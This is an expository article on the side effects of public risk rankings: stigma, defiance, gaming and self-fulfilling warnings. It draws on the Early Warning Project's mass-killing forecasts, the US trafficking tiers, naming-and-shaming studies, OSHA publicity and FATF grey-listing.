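# Side effects of publishing risk rankings of states, companies and AI developers

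## What a public risk ranking is and how it can affect the actors it names

A public risk ranking is a published ordering, grading or list of named actors, mostly states and companies, based on their estimated danger or how well they manage it. For example, the US State Department sorts countries into tiers by their efforts against human trafficking. The Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, names the countries whose controls it finds weak. The AI Safety Index gives letter grades to companies that develop advanced AI. The organisation that produces and publishes a ranking is its rater.

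Raters usually hope that a published ranking will inform its readers and lead the actors it names to reform. Any other result is a side effect. Side effects arise because the named actors, and everyone who deals with them, can read the ranking and respond, and their responses can change the risk itself. For example, depositors who find their bank on a list of shaky banks may withdraw their money, and the bank may fail for that reason alone.

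### Forecasts, grades and lists

A risk forecast estimates how likely an event is for a named actor, such as a 7.5% chance of a mass killing. A conduct grade rates what a named actor does to manage risk, such as a C+ for safety practices. An actor can have a better grade than another and still have a higher risk. For example, a chemical company that handles a lethal gas with great care may deserve an A for conduct but still be more likely to have a deadly accident than a careless soap maker.

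Anyone can score forecasts against what later happens, but only over many cases, because a 7.5% chance is compatible with either outcome in any single case. A conduct grade has no comparable test, so its value depends on the rater's criteria. But it can show the actor what to change. A company marked down for having no whistleblowing policy can write one, whereas a forecast may rest on facts that nobody can change, such as a country's region or the date of its independence.

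The effects also depend on the form of publication. A full ranking gives every actor a place, so one always comes last even if all are safe, and the difference in risk between neighboring places can be large or almost zero. Letter grades allow every actor to pass or every actor to fail, but they hide differences within a band and exaggerate differences between actors just above and just below its edge. A blacklist names only the actors whose risk is above a threshold, and readers may assume that everyone else has been cleared, which the rater may not have intended.

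### How the Early Warning Project ranks countries

The Early Warning Project, which the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum runs with Dartmouth College, publishes a risk forecast as a full ranking. It grew out of the political scientist Benjamin Valentino's work building similar models for the State Department. In The Dartmouth's *Spotlight on the Early Warning Project* (2024), he recalled thinking that the public should have something like them too. The public version came out in 2015. *Taking Stock of Early Warning for Atrocity Prevention* (Zapata, Abdulshafi and colleagues, 2022) calls it the first publicly available early warning system for mass atrocities.

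The Early Warning Project's *Countries at Risk for Intrastate Mass Killing 2024–25* (2024) defines a mass killing as one in which armed groups in a country, whether soldiers, rebels or militias, deliberately kill at least 1,000 noncombatant civilians there within a year or less, targeting them as members of a particular group. This excludes killings by a foreign army, such as Russian attacks on civilians in Ukraine. The forecast covers only new episodes. Myanmar already had three mass killings under way at the end of 2023, so its 10.1% estimate for 2024–25 was the chance of another, with a different perpetrator or a different group of victims. The United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Why We Assess Risks of Mass Killing Rather Than Genocide* explains that the museum forecasts mass killing instead of genocide partly because a model needs past cases to learn from, and genocides are too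 rare to supply enough.

The researchers collect more than thirty variables for each country from public sources, including infant mortality, population, recent coup attempts, battle deaths, bans on political parties and the share of people who face discrimination. The data for each variable must cover nearly all countries and go back decades, so the researchers leave out some plausible warning signs, including dangerous speech, for which no such data exist.

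The Early Warning Project's *Methodology* describes how these data become a forecast. The researchers identified past mass killings, trained several algorithms on the years 1960 to 2015, and compared them on data that had played no part in the training. They chose a logistic regression, which gives each risk factor x a weight b and adds up the results:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₖxₖ

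Here p is the probability of a new mass killing within two years. The left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds, which can take any value while p stays between 0 and 1. With so many factors and only one or two new mass killings a year to learn from, the model can easily fit chance patterns in the past data. The researchers therefore add "elastic-net" regularisation, a penalty that shrinks large weights and sets the least useful ones to zero. Every year they use the latest data to calculate p for each country and rank the countries by the result.

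None of the weights measures a cause. Countries that have not ratified a certain protocol to the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights have a higher estimated risk, but the Early Warning Project warns that persuading them to ratify it would not necessarily prevent any killing. Venezuela ranked only 81st in 2024–25, during a severe human rights crisis, and its location in the Americas lowered its estimate more than any other factor. A government that wanted to improve its rank would therefore learn little from the formula about how to do so.

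The Early Warning Project calls the top 30 countries in its ranking high-risk, but its *How to Use Our Statistical Risk Assessments* adds that "high" is relative. In 2024–25, only Chad, Sudan, Myanmar and Pakistan had estimates above 10%. Bangladesh, ranked 13th, had an estimate of 4.9%. The project's *Ranking of All Countries* says that some estimates at the bottom are virtually indistinguishable from zero, so the order there means very little.

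The Early Warning Project's *Accuracy of Our Forecasting Model* (2020) applied the model retrospectively to the years since 1994. Of the 33 new mass killings that began in that period, 21 (64%) were in countries that the model would have ranked in the top 30. For three of the twelve misses, Somalia in 2007 and Syria in 2011 and 2012, the model made no forecast because data were missing. Given a random case that ended in mass killing and a random case that did not, the model scores the first higher about 85% of the time, which is respectable for so rare an event. But if every estimate of 4% or more counts as a warning, the model produces about twenty false alarms for each correct warning.

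A country's exact rank is less stable than its membership in the top group. South Sudan moved from 86th to 18th between the Early Warning Project's 2023–24 and 2024–25 lists, although its data had hardly changed. The project attributed the move to minor changes in its model. But the project's *Countries at Risk for Mass Killing 2022–23* (2022) reports a test in which researchers made small random changes to the historical data and recalculated the rankings. Each of the previous year's 19 highest-risk countries consistently stayed in the top 30.

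### India in the list of December 2025

The Early Warning Project's *Countries at Risk for a New Intrastate Mass Killing*, the summary of its 2025–26 results, ranks India fourth, after Myanmar, Chad and Sudan. The Indian news site The Wire reported that the ranking covers 168 countries and gives India a 7.5% chance of a new mass killing by the end of 2026. The forecast uses data from 2024 and covers 2025 and 2026, so eleven of its twenty-four months had passed when the list appeared.

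The same estimate of India's risk can be reported as "fourth of 168" or "92.5% likely not to happen." The rank places India among the worst 3% of countries and suggests an emergency, while the percentage suggests something that a busy reader can safely ignore. The rank only compares countries with one another, so India would still be fourth if the risk in every country fell by nine-tenths. The percentage alone doesn't show that India's 7.5% risk is more than four times the average estimate in the previous year's list, which was 1.6%. A one-in-thirteen chance that at least a thousand people will be killed for belonging to a particular group is a good reason for prevention, but a poor reason to describe a country as on the brink.

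Press coverage shows how easily a high rank gets confused with a high probability. Clarion India's *India Faces High Risk of Large-scale Violence, Warns US Holocaust Museum* gave the estimate as "75 per cent". The figure is probably missing a decimal point, but an editor who has just read "fourth in the world" has little reason to question it. The article also listed hate speech among the factors in the model, which contains no such variable.

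Ranks can also lead readers to see trends. The AIDEM's *India as a Global Flashpoint* (2026) called fourth place the sharpest deterioration in India's risk profile since global assessments of this kind began. Earlier lists contradict that. India ranked second for 2021–22, with an estimated risk of 14.4%, according to Scroll.in's *India is at high risk for mass killings, says senior US official*. The United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Rising Mass Atrocity Risks in India* described this as the country's highest risk and rank up to then. The next year's list put India eighth with 7.4%, The Wire reported. Between that list and the one of December 2025, India rose four places to fourth, while its estimated risk rose by 0.1 percentage points.

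Even the fall from 14.4% to 7.4% may be weak evidence of change in India. The project attributed most of the drop in rank to a better score for men's freedom of movement, and calculated that India would otherwise have come first. The project no longer lists that variable among its published data sources. Comparisons across years therefore mix changes in the country with changes in the method, and a reader who sees only the ranks cannot separate them.

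### What Woocher expected in 2011

Some of this trouble was foreseeable. Four years before the launch, the museum held a seminar on whether to build a public warning system. Lawrence Woocher set out the case for the participants in *Is a Public Early Warning System Necessary?* (Woocher, 2011). He is now research director at the museum's centre for genocide prevention, which runs the project.

Governments already had their own warning systems, but Woocher argued that a public one would give them and everyone else an independent check on government analysis. Aid organisations and governments could use it to direct preventive work, advocates could use it to lobby, and scholars could use it to build up knowledge of what precedes atrocities. Woocher also recorded the main objection, common among non-governmental organisations at the time, that "early warning is not the problem" because experts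 and journalists always see trouble coming and politicians lack the will to act. The project's later experience partly supports this objection. The project acknowledged in its 2022 and 2024 reports that the warnings about cases such as the genocide of the Rohingya in Myanmar did not prompt enough early action.

Most of the risks Woocher lists concern how people would receive the forecasts. People would read probabilities as confident predictions despite any caveats, and numbers would make this worse. Any system would appear wrong about some countries, because false alarms and missed cases are unavoidable with rare events. Users would distrust a method that relies on crude data such as infant mortality. *The red flags all around us*, an editorial on the 2025–26 list in the Indian newspaper DT Next, supports the last point. It remarks that Indian analysts would scoff at the use of population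 size, though it still considers the conclusions worth heeding.

Woocher's memo mentions harm to the named countries only once. Woocher observed that publicly suggesting that a country is at risk of genocide is politically charged, and that any organisation will have reasons unrelated to the true risk for naming a country or leaving it out. Some of these reasons may be legitimate, "such as the 'do no harm' imperative", but Woocher worried that such considerations might corrupt the analysis. The memo does not explain whom a warning could harm or how, and it gives no cases. A government might turn on the minority that the warning was meant to protect, or expel the aid workers it suspects of supplying the evidence, but these are guesses. The memo's recommendations concern the rater's own position: sharing the political risk among several sponsoring organisations, committing to at least five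 years, taking great care over communication, and letting users compare their own judgements with the system's.

### The audiences of a ranking and its side effects

The Early Warning Project has no power over any country, so its list can have an effect only through the people who read it. The readers of most public risk rankings fall into four groups.

One audience for a public risk ranking is the actor it names. The ministers of a ranked state or the managers of a ranked company may respond by making reforms, disputing the method, or trying to raise their score without reforming.

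A ranking can also affect an actor through its citizens and staff, who may press their leaders to change or close ranks with them. In January 2026 the Sufi Islamic Board, an organisation of Indian Sufi Muslims, wrote to the US Holocaust Museum to reject India's listing. *Sufi Islamic Board Objects To US Holocaust Museum* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) reports that the board called the warning sensationalist and bad for communal harmony, and argued that it helped extremists abroad who want to radicalise young Indians. The article contains no evidence that this has happened. The board also objected to the word "Holocaust", although the list forecasts mass killing and makes no comparison to the Holocaust, so part of the offence may come from the museum's name.

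Investors and customers matter most to companies, and to states that need to borrow. They can withdraw without having to prove anything.

Finally, other governments can act on a country's ranking. The US Global Fragility Act of 2019 names the museum's assessment among the lists used to help decide which countries get priority in US stabilisation policy. At a panel in 2022, Rashad Hussain, the US ambassador for religious freedom, cited India's second place in the ranking. Scroll.in reported that Hussain also said there that the US was raising its concerns directly with the Indian government.

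The side effects differ in who reacts and in which direction the reaction pushes the risk.

| Side effect | Definition |
|---|---|
| Stigma | Others treat an actor worse because of the label than the underlying facts alone would lead them to. |
| Defiance | The named actor or its supporters back the criticised conduct more strongly than before. |
| Gaming | An actor raises its score without reducing the risk that the score stands for. |
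| False reassurance | An actor or its audience becomes less careful because of a good rating that does not justify it. |
| Self-fulfilling ranking | Publication makes the predicted event more likely. |
| Self-defeating ranking | Publication makes the predicted event less likely, so that an accurate warning may look wrong. |

These effects can overlap. Investors who shun a country because of its label stigmatise it, and if the loss of income then helps to set off the predicted violence, the ranking is also self-fulfilling. A self-defeating ranking, unlike the others, has the result that people hope for when they issue a warning, and its only harm is to make them look less accurate.

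### Why the effects are hard to measure

The effect of publication on an actor is the difference between how it fared and how it would have fared without publication. Comparing badly rated actors with well-rated ones does not measure this effect, because the two groups already differed before they were rated. For example, seven of the top 15 countries in the 2024–25 list were already experiencing mass killings. If those countries attract less foreign investment than countries further down the list, war is enough to explain the difference, and the list may have had no effect.

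An actor's score can change from one year to the next even if the actor does not. A very bad score usually reflects real weakness plus some bad luck or measurement error, which rarely recurs in full. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rater scores companies out of 100, that the average is 60 with the same spread each year, and that scores in successive years correlate at 0.7. The best forecast of a company's next score is then the average plus 0.7 times its current distance from the average. For a company at 30, that gives 60 + 0.7 × (30 − 60) = 39, a gain of nine points without any change in the company. A company at 90 would be forecast to fall to 81. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. The rater may well claim credit for the gain as the reform it hoped for, and the fall can look like the complacency that critics fear praise will cause.

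Warnings of rare events are also hard to evaluate because, as Woocher pointed out, nobody can observe what would have happened without the warning. A listed country that stays peaceful can't simply be counted as a success for prevention, since countries flagged as high risk usually avoid a new mass killing whether or not the warning is published. The museum's accuracy test had twenty false alarms for every mass killing, mostly from years before 2015, when there was no public list. Sierra Leone's estimated risk, for example, stayed above 10% from 1994 to 2003, and no new mass killing began there.

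Mass killings are also too rare for even a large effect to be detected. In the museum's test, about 21 began in top-30 countries over roughly a quarter of a century. If publication prevented a third of such killings, the expected number over the next period of that length would be 14. But if publication did nothing and the underlying rate stayed at 21, there would still be about a 7% chance of seeing 14 or fewer, so the project could not be confident that it had saved any lives.

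Researchers can use better designs to study outcomes that are more common than massacres. They can compare actors just above and just below a cut-off, such as the countries ranked 30th and 31st, which have almost the same estimated risk although only one is labelled "high-risk". They can also track similar actors, some covered by a rater and some not, or run an experiment that shows a rating to some people at random and withholds it from others. These methods can detect changes in laws, lending, news coverage or public opinion within a few years.

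## Reform or defiance: how named actors respond

Raters publish risk rankings partly because they expect embarrassed actors to reform. Some stigma or gaming may be acceptable if those actors usually do, but even small side effects are hard to justify if reform is rare.

### The reputational argument

The US State Department's trafficking tiers, published every year since 2001, show how public rankings are meant to work. A government in Tier 1 fully meets American minimum standards, which require it to outlaw trafficking, pursue traffickers and protect victims. A government in Tier 2 falls short but makes significant efforts to comply. The Tier 2 Watch List is for governments whose efforts are seriously deficient, and Tier 3 is for those that fall short and make no significant effort. The tiers grade a government's conduct, so a country with a great deal of trafficking can be in Tier 1 if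 its government fights the problem hard enough.

The US State Department's first trafficking report put Israel in Tier 3. Israeli politicians, civil servants and police had all but ignored trafficking in the 1990s, but after the report they opened more investigations, raided brothels and began to assist victims (Efrat and Yair 2022, *International rankings and public opinion*). In 2012 the State Department moved Israel up to Tier 1.

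This worked because four conditions were met. Israeli officials noticed the rating, and they cared about it because they feared for the country's reputation. They could act on it, since police can raid a brothel within weeks. The rater also rewarded the effort, although Israel did not reach the top tier until eleven years after the first report.

Each of these premises can fail separately. Ministers may not notice a rating, or may ignore it until someone at home presses them to act, as Thai bankers did when they demanded new money-laundering laws after an international blacklisting. A leader who needs neither voters nor foreign partners has less reason to care about a rating than one who needs both. A state without working courts can't prosecute traffickers, even if its ministers are ashamed of their rating. And an actor that reforms only to get a better grade has no reason to continue if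 the grade doesn't improve.

An atrocity forecast may get as much attention as a trafficking tier, but governments are less able to improve their place in it, and reforms take longer to show. Some of the factors in the Early Warning Project's model are beyond any government's control. The project's December 2025 list used data from 2024, so a government that ended all discrimination in January 2025 would have got no credit for it in that list.

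The evidence on the trafficking tiers extends beyond Israel. The political scientists Judith Kelley and Beth Simmons compared many countries and found that a low tier can push governments to make trafficking a crime, especially if they are on the Watch List or in Tier 3. But the United States assigns these tiers, and a government may worry more about its relations with Washington than about its reputation. A museum or think tank that published the same grades could not count on the same response.

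### Does condemnation reduce killing?

Atrocities are the hardest test of the reputational argument, since a government that is massacring civilians may have little reputation left to protect. Krain (2012), in *J'Accuse! Does Naming and Shaming Perpetrators Reduce the Severity of Genocides or Politicides?*, examined genocides and politicides (mass killings of political opponents) under way between 1976 and 2008. Krain used ordered logit, a regression method for ranked outcomes, to estimate whether public condemnation made the killing less severe. Condemnation by Amnesty International, the media of the global North and the UN Commission on Human Rights each had a statistically significant effect in reducing severity.

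A statistically significant effect is unlikely to be due to chance, but it may still be small. Michael Broache and Kate Cronin-Furman later estimated the size of the effect, according to Peace Science Digest's *Identifying the Most Effective Form of Intervention to Mitigate Mass Atrocities*. They counted Amnesty's reports and press releases on each country from 1975 to 2008, and separated killings of political opponents (politicides) from killings of ethnic groups. In a typical politicide, a single Amnesty report was associated with a rise from 63% to 66.5% in the chance that the killing would become less severe. If the report caused the rise, about 29 reports, each on a different case, would bring about one extra decline in severity. That effect is small, but a report costs far less than a military intervention.

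Broache and Cronin-Furman found no such effect when the killers chose their victims by ethnic identity. They suggest that a government can compromise more easily with political opponents than with an ethnic group, so it has more reason to heed criticism when its victims are political opponents, but they could not test this explanation. Their study covers almost the same years as Krain's and relies on the same organisation's publications, so the two are not independent evidence.

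Neither study can establish that condemnation caused the declines, because Amnesty does not choose its targets at random. If Amnesty publishes most when killing is at its peak, killing would decline somewhat anyway, for the same reason that a company with a terrible score tends to do better the next year. But the true effect could be larger than the estimate if Amnesty concentrates on the most determined killers.

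Condemnation is also rarely the only pressure on a government. The US Holocaust Memorial Museum's *The Effect of Naming And Shaming on Mass Atrocities and Closely-Related Outcomes* gives the example of Guinea, where security forces opened fire on peaceful protesters in a stadium in September 2009 and killed more than 150. American officials publicly blamed the head of the junta, Moussa Dadis Camara, and France and the UN Secretary-General also condemned the killings. But the European Union and two African organisations also imposed sanctions, the International Criminal Court opened an investigation, and in December Camara was wounded in an assassination attempt and left the country. Elections followed in 2010, and the assassination attempt may have done more to bring them about than the condemnation did.

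The museum's other example is Sudan. US officials called the killing in Darfur a genocide in 2004 and often held President Omar al-Bashir personally responsible. Al-Bashir stayed in power until 2019, and the violence continued, though at a lower level.

The current version of *Naming and shaming*, a research review by the US Holocaust Memorial Museum, covers 23 reports. Only two are about mass atrocities, and the other 21 concern related outcomes, such as killings of civilians, human rights violations and the return of conflict. Their findings conflict on whether naming and shaming helps, and they contain little evidence on what makes it work. An earlier version, based on 19 reports, identified one factor with moderate support: criticism seems to work better when it comes from an international organisation of governments.

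All this research concerns violence that has already begun, not forecasts of violence. Someone who condemns a massacre can name the victims and demand that the killing stop, but a forecaster can only point to a probability, and the government can reply that nothing has happened. That reply will usually prove correct, since most such warnings are false alarms. But leaders who have not yet ordered any killing have no crime to hide, and may find it easier to change course. Studies of condemnation can't show which of these differences matters more.

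### What happened when a US regulator publicised safety violations

The evidence on companies is stronger, because regulators deal with thousands of them under fixed rules. *Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson, 2020) uses one such rule. In 2009 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates workplace safety in much of the United States, adopted a common policy of issuing press releases about inspections that led to penalties of at least $40,000, or $45,000 in some regions. Only about 1% of inspections led to penalties that large. OSHA sent the releases to local newspapers and trade magazines.

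OSHA did not announce the threshold, so managers had no reason to haggle their penalties down to just below it. A factory with a $41,000 penalty is therefore much like one with a $39,000 penalty, except that the public is more likely to hear about it. Any later difference between them is probably due to the publicity.

Johnson looked mainly at other workplaces in the same sector within five kilometres, whose managers were likely to have seen the news. In the published study's online appendix, Johnson reports that workplaces near one just above the threshold had 0.40 fewer violations at later inspections than workplaces near one just below it. But OSHA's offices did not follow the rule strictly, and crossing the threshold raised the chance of a press release by only 24 percentage points. To find the effect of an actual press release, Johnson in essence divided one number by the other:

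0.40 / 0.24 ≈ 1.7 fewer violations per inspection

This is a fall of about 73% from the average of 2.3 violations. The margin of error is wide, from roughly 0.4 to 2.9 fewer violations, but even the low end is a good result for one press release. The effect within 50 kilometres was smaller, at 0.66 fewer violations. Injuries also fell. Johnson estimates that OSHA would have needed 210 additional inspections to improve compliance as much as one press release did.

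Most of these neighbouring workplaces had never been named in a press release. They seem to have reduced violations to avoid being named next, probably because they feared how their own workers would react. Where unions were strong, a press release led to 1.77 fewer violations at workplaces within ten kilometres, but where unions were weak, it had no detectable effect. Bad publicity apparently works only where someone can use it, for example to demand safer conditions or higher pay.

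Another possible explanation is that managers learned from the news which rules OSHA was enforcing. If so, they should have concentrated on the rules that the press release mentioned. Johnson found that violations of those rules and of all other rules fell by the same amount, 0.22 per inspection, and concluded that this kind of learning was not the reason. But violations of the publicised rules were less common to begin with, so they fell by about 25%, compared with 15% for the others, and some managers may therefore have learned from the news after all.

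The results for the publicised workplaces are less certain. Those just above the threshold had 1.40 fewer violations at later inspections than those just below. But inspectors often return because of a complaint or an accident, and when Johnson excluded such visits, the difference shrank to 0.64 and could easily have been due to chance. Johnson (2017), in the working-paper version of *Regulation by Shaming*, called the results for these workplaces "suggestive". A study of only the named companies would therefore have missed the best-established benefit of naming them.

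A full ranking may not have the same benefit. Any company can stay out of OSHA's press releases by keeping its workplace safe, whatever its competitors do. In a full ranking, a company that improves can still drop if others improve more.

Ratings of companies' environmental records also seem to prompt improvement, though the evidence is weaker. Chatterji and Toffel (2010), in *How firms respond to being rated*, studied ratings that help investors choose "socially responsible" companies. They expected the strongest response from poorly rated companies, especially those that could improve cheaply or had most to gain. Johnson lists their study among those in which disclosure led companies to improve. According to Chicago Booth's *One Way to Tame Polluters*, the sociologists Amanda Sharkey and Patricia Bromley found a similar pattern in toxic emissions, with poorly rated companies tending to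 cut emissions more than those with good ratings or none. In highly regulated industries, even unrated companies changed their behaviour as more of their peers were rated, much as the neighbours did in Johnson's study.

Some of the improvement among poorly rated companies may be regression to the mean. Johnson largely avoids this problem by comparing companies just above and just below a threshold, whose records were almost equally bad.

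### Why criticism can backfire

If an actor ignores a bad rating, the rater has wasted some effort. Defiance is worse because it builds support for the conduct the rater wanted to stop. The political scientist Rochelle Terman explains defiance as a defence of status. People get some of their self-esteem from the groups they belong to, including their country. When foreigners condemn the country, its citizens may feel that they have lost standing too, and they can defend its honour by backing the condemned practice. Leaders can encourage this by presenting the criticism as an attack on national sovereignty.

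Snyder (2019), in *Backlash against human rights shaming*, adds that it is hard to shame a government without also shaming its people. The ten latest Human Rights Watch reports that Snyder examined in March 2019 all criticised top policymakers, but in every case the abuse or neglect reflected attitudes widespread in the society, such as prejudice against a minority or neglect of disabled people. Many ordinary readers could therefore feel accused. Religious and political leaders can recruit them into a movement against the foreign critics, and if the movement lasts, reformers may end up further from their goal than when they started.

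Snyder puts rankings at the mild end of a scale from factual reporting to emotional denunciation, since rankings don't describe anyone as cruel or inhuman. They should therefore be less provocative than denunciation. But a ranking also compares a country with others that its citizens may look down on or regard as rivals, and many raters make these comparisons on purpose to create pressure.

### An experiment with the trafficking tiers

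In 2021 the State Department lowered Israel from Tier 1 to Tier 2, citing, among other things, a fall in investigations, prosecutions and convictions. Efrat and Yair used the demotion to test how the public reacts to such a grade. They surveyed 1,135 Israelis, all of whom read a short text about human trafficking in Israel and learned that the State Department had criticised the country for doing too little about it. One group received no further information. Other groups also read that the State Department had demoted Israel, either to Tier 2 or, falsely, to Tier 3. Some of these respondents were also told that India, Nigeria and Kazakhstan were in the same tier. Efrat and Yair then asked whether Israel should invest more in fighting trafficking, even if that meant investing less in fighting other crimes.

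Among respondents who read about the criticism but no tier, 46.0% said yes. Reading about a demotion to Tier 2 made no difference (45.4%), but reading about a demotion to Tier 3 reduced support to 37.0%. When respondents also read which other countries were in Tier 3, support was 45%.

Efrat and Yair had expected bad grades to increase support for action, and had thought a backlash unlikely. The United States is a friend that most Israelis admire, and the criticism concerned failures the government could correct, not Israeli culture. The result is therefore surprising, but the evidence for it is fragile. If a Tier 3 grade had no effect, a gap of nine points or more would still appear about 6% of the time. When Efrat and Yair included the respondents who had read about other countries, the gap shrank to five points, which could well be chance. Adjusting for religiosity, political views and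 other characteristics made the backlash statistically clearer, but average support fell only from 0.61 to 0.56 on a scale from 0 to 1.

The evidence that naming other countries helped is weaker still. Efrat and Yair suggest it may have helped because respondents took comfort in not being singled out, or because they wanted Israel to distance itself from countries they considered inferior. The result does not fit a theory by Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson, who argue that publicising violations can make them look normal and so weaken the norm. If it had done so here, naming other offenders should have reduced support further.

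The experiment measured what people said minutes after reading a short text, and it took place in Israel, which faces constant foreign criticism. But Efrat and Yair cite studies that also found backlash among citizens of China and Serbia, and among Americans who read that human rights groups had criticised prolonged solitary confinement in the United States.

The public's reaction to Tier 3 in 2021 was also very different from officials' reaction in 2001, which makes sense if officials have more to lose. A minister may have to explain the grade to foreign counterparts or answer for it in an election. Ordinary citizens can take offense at it without risking their jobs.

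### When foreign criticism increased support for compliance

Tingley and Tomz, in *The Effects of Naming and Shaming on Public Support for Compliance*, got the opposite result with the Paris Agreement on climate change, which has no legal penalties and relies on social pressure. They asked 2,884 Americans to imagine that the United States had joined the agreement and pledged to cut its carbon emissions by 25%. Respondents then read that the government had done nothing, had cut emissions by 5%, or had kept its promise in full. Half also read that many countries said the US should be ashamed of itself.

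| What the government did | Approval without foreign criticism | Approval with foreign criticism |
|---|---|---|
| Passed no new laws | 17% | 16% |
| Cut emissions by 5% | 64% | 42% |
| Cut emissions by 25% | 73% | 70% |

Criticism mattered most when the government had partly kept its promise. Without criticism, keeping the whole promise earned it only nine more points of approval than keeping a fifth of it. If other countries criticised the government only when it fell short, that gap would be about thirty points. Criticism of complete inaction had almost no effect, perhaps because approval was already too low to fall much further.

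These results may not contradict the Israeli ones, because the experiments made different comparisons. Tingley and Tomz compared criticism with no criticism. In Efrat and Yair's experiment, even the comparison group read that the State Department had criticised Israel, so the nine-point fall is the effect of adding the worst grade to that criticism. Perhaps plain criticism raises support for reform and a humiliating grade takes some of it away. The subject may matter too, since an accusation of tolerating the abuse of trafficked women might cause more resentment than one about carbon emissions.

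### How governments answer

A government can try to influence how its citizens react to criticism by giving them a reason to dismiss it. China, for example, has accused Western states of using human rights to put political pressure on developing countries. The Sufi Islamic Board, a non-governmental group, made a similar argument in its letter rejecting India's place on the museum's list, claiming that the warning served extremists abroad.

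Tingley and Tomz tested how well a government's replies to foreign criticism work. When the US government had cut emissions by only 5%, foreign criticism reduced its approval by 22 points. The loss was 16 points if the government told other countries not to meddle and accused them of trying to hurt or control the United States, and only 8 points if it apologised and promised to do more. Defiance helped somewhat with Republicans and independents but backfired among Democrats, so a leader who cares only about certain voters may still choose it.

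A government that has broken a promise can admit it and set a date for keeping it, but an apology makes less sense in reply to an atrocity forecast. A government with a 7.5% risk of mass killing may have done nothing to apologise for, and a promise not to commit mass killing would sound like an admission of guilt. It could announce measures to protect minorities, but denial is easier, and a forecast identifies no specific failure for it to deny. A rater that wants a constructive response could publish a few concrete recommendations with the estimate.

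### What makes reform more likely than defiance

According to Snyder, shaming is least likely to misfire when it targets specific behaviour that the actor can change, comes from inside the group, avoids denouncing popular attitudes, and also pressures the people who help the offender. The tiers meet some of these conditions well, because they deal with laws, prosecutions and care for victims, which governments can improve without anyone giving up a cherished tradition. Israelis still seem to have bristled at Tier 3, so a rater can follow much of this advice and cause offence anyway.

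The evidence is less clear on how much the critic's identity matters. Earlier research found that governments respond better to human rights criticism from allies than from adversaries. But when Tingley and Tomz varied who criticised US climate policy, approval fell 13 to 19 points in every case, with no clear difference between allies and others.

Support for reform inside the country or company is probably more important. Snyder notes that shaming works best where civil society already resists a repressive state, and that improvements after a bad ranking depend on conditions such as democracy, a message that fits citizens' values, and enough money to comply. Johnson's results for strong and weak unions support this. If nobody inside can use a bad rating to press for reform, it may only give the leadership a grievance.

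Kelley and Simmons found some of the strongest effects on governments in the worst category, but that is also where Efrat and Yair found the backlash among citizens. A rater that mainly wants to influence officials may do well to keep a harsh bottom tier. One that relies on public pressure might be better off without it, or could at least make sure that news of the grade mentions the other countries that received it.

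Efrat and Yair suggest another way to make a bad result easier to accept: comparing countries with their own past performance instead of with one another. Nobody would come last, and a government would get credit for progress even if its neighbours moved faster. They did not test this, and their experiment gives some reason to doubt it. Israelis took the worst grade better when they knew who else had received it, and a comparison with only a country's own past would not tell them that.

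## Stigma: how outsiders treat a named actor

Banks, investors and aid donors also read public risk rankings, and they can take their money elsewhere. If a bank learns from a public list that a country hardly supervises its financial system, and then checks payments from that country more carefully, it is responding to new information, as the rater intended. The response becomes stigma only if the bank treats the country worse than it would have if it had known the same facts but not seen the label.

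Stigma in this sense can arise without prejudice. A compliance officer may believe that a listed country is no riskier than its unlisted neighbour, but still avoid it because a regulator might later ask why the bank did business there.

The test for stigma is whether outsiders treat an actor worse when its label changes but the facts about it do not. Such cases are hard to find, because raters usually change a label when they think the facts have changed. Listings by the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) come fairly close, because banks can usually learn about a country's weaknesses well before the FATF lists it.

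### How a country is listed and removed

The black list, one of two lists the FATF keeps, is for countries with serious weaknesses in their defences against money laundering and terrorist financing, such as Iran. In *High-Risk Jurisdictions subject to a Call for Action*, the FATF urges all governments to apply extra checks to dealings with these countries and, in the worst cases, countermeasures. A bank that turns away an Iranian customer may therefore be doing so only because official rules require it.

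The grey list is for countries that have agreed to fix their weaknesses by set dates. The FATF does not call for extra checks on them, so the grey list is a better place to look for stigma. The June 2026 version, *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring* (FATF, 2026), has 22 entries, including poor countries such as Yemen and Haiti and rich ones such as Monaco and Kuwait.

*Do Warnings Change Behavior?*, by the economists Lagarda and Verastegui (2026), describes the evaluation that comes before a listing. About five experts spend roughly ten working days in the country. At least 27 weeks then pass before the FATF's members discuss the report, and the country can dispute the draft in the meantime. In a talk at the UCLA Burkle Center, the political scientist Julia Morse explained that a country with enough failing grades automatically becomes eligible for listing, but the FATF gives it time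 to improve and names it only if progress is too slow.

The FATF updates the lists every February, June and October. A country leaves the grey list when the FATF decides that the country has dealt with the weaknesses listed in its action plan. Algeria and Namibia left for this reason in June 2026, when the FATF also added Bosnia and Herzegovina and Iraq, according to the New Zealand Department of Internal Affairs' *Jurisdictions under increased monitoring* (2026).

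### Why banks react without orders

Banks have to verify their customers' identities and look harder at the risky ones, and regulators fine banks that don't. Morse put the fines for anti-money-laundering failures in 2021 at close to $2 billion. But the rules leave banks unsure how to judge the risk of a whole country. With an official list, a bank can do this with little effort, and a bank that ignored the list would have trouble defending itself if something went wrong.

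National regulators add to the pressure. The Securities Commission of The Bahamas, in its *Financial Action Task Force Public Statement* (2026), encouraged firms to consider the grey list in their risk assessments, though it acknowledged that the FATF does not call for enhanced checks. Such advice doesn't require firms to drop customers, but few will want to disregard it.

Much of the reaction is automatic. Lagarda and Verastegui explain that many banks build country-risk categories into their software and typically update them only when the FATF publishes a list. After a country is listed, a payment that would previously have gone straight through may have to wait for staff to review it. If the country brings in little business, a bank may find it cheaper to leave altogether, which bankers call de-risking.

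Stigma also depends on which other names are on the list. Morse pointed out that many listed countries are middle-sized emerging economies that don't look especially dangerous, and that they appear alongside Syria and Yemen.

### Laws passed to escape the list

Morse credits the lists with the rapid spread of strong laws against terrorist financing. In 2001, fewer than ten countries had made it a crime to finance terrorism. Political will surged after the September 11 attacks, but many of the laws that followed had large gaps, and only about 20 countries had strong ones by 2009. The FATF began its current form of listing in February 2010, and about six years later more than 100 countries had strong laws.

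In *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (2019), Morse calls the mechanism market enforcement. International banks move resources away from a listed country. Local banks and companies then find it slower and more expensive to deal with the rest of the world, so they press their government to pass the laws that will end the listing. Banks rarely lobby for more regulation of themselves. In the Philippines, companies that handle money sent home by workers abroad also lobbied for these laws.

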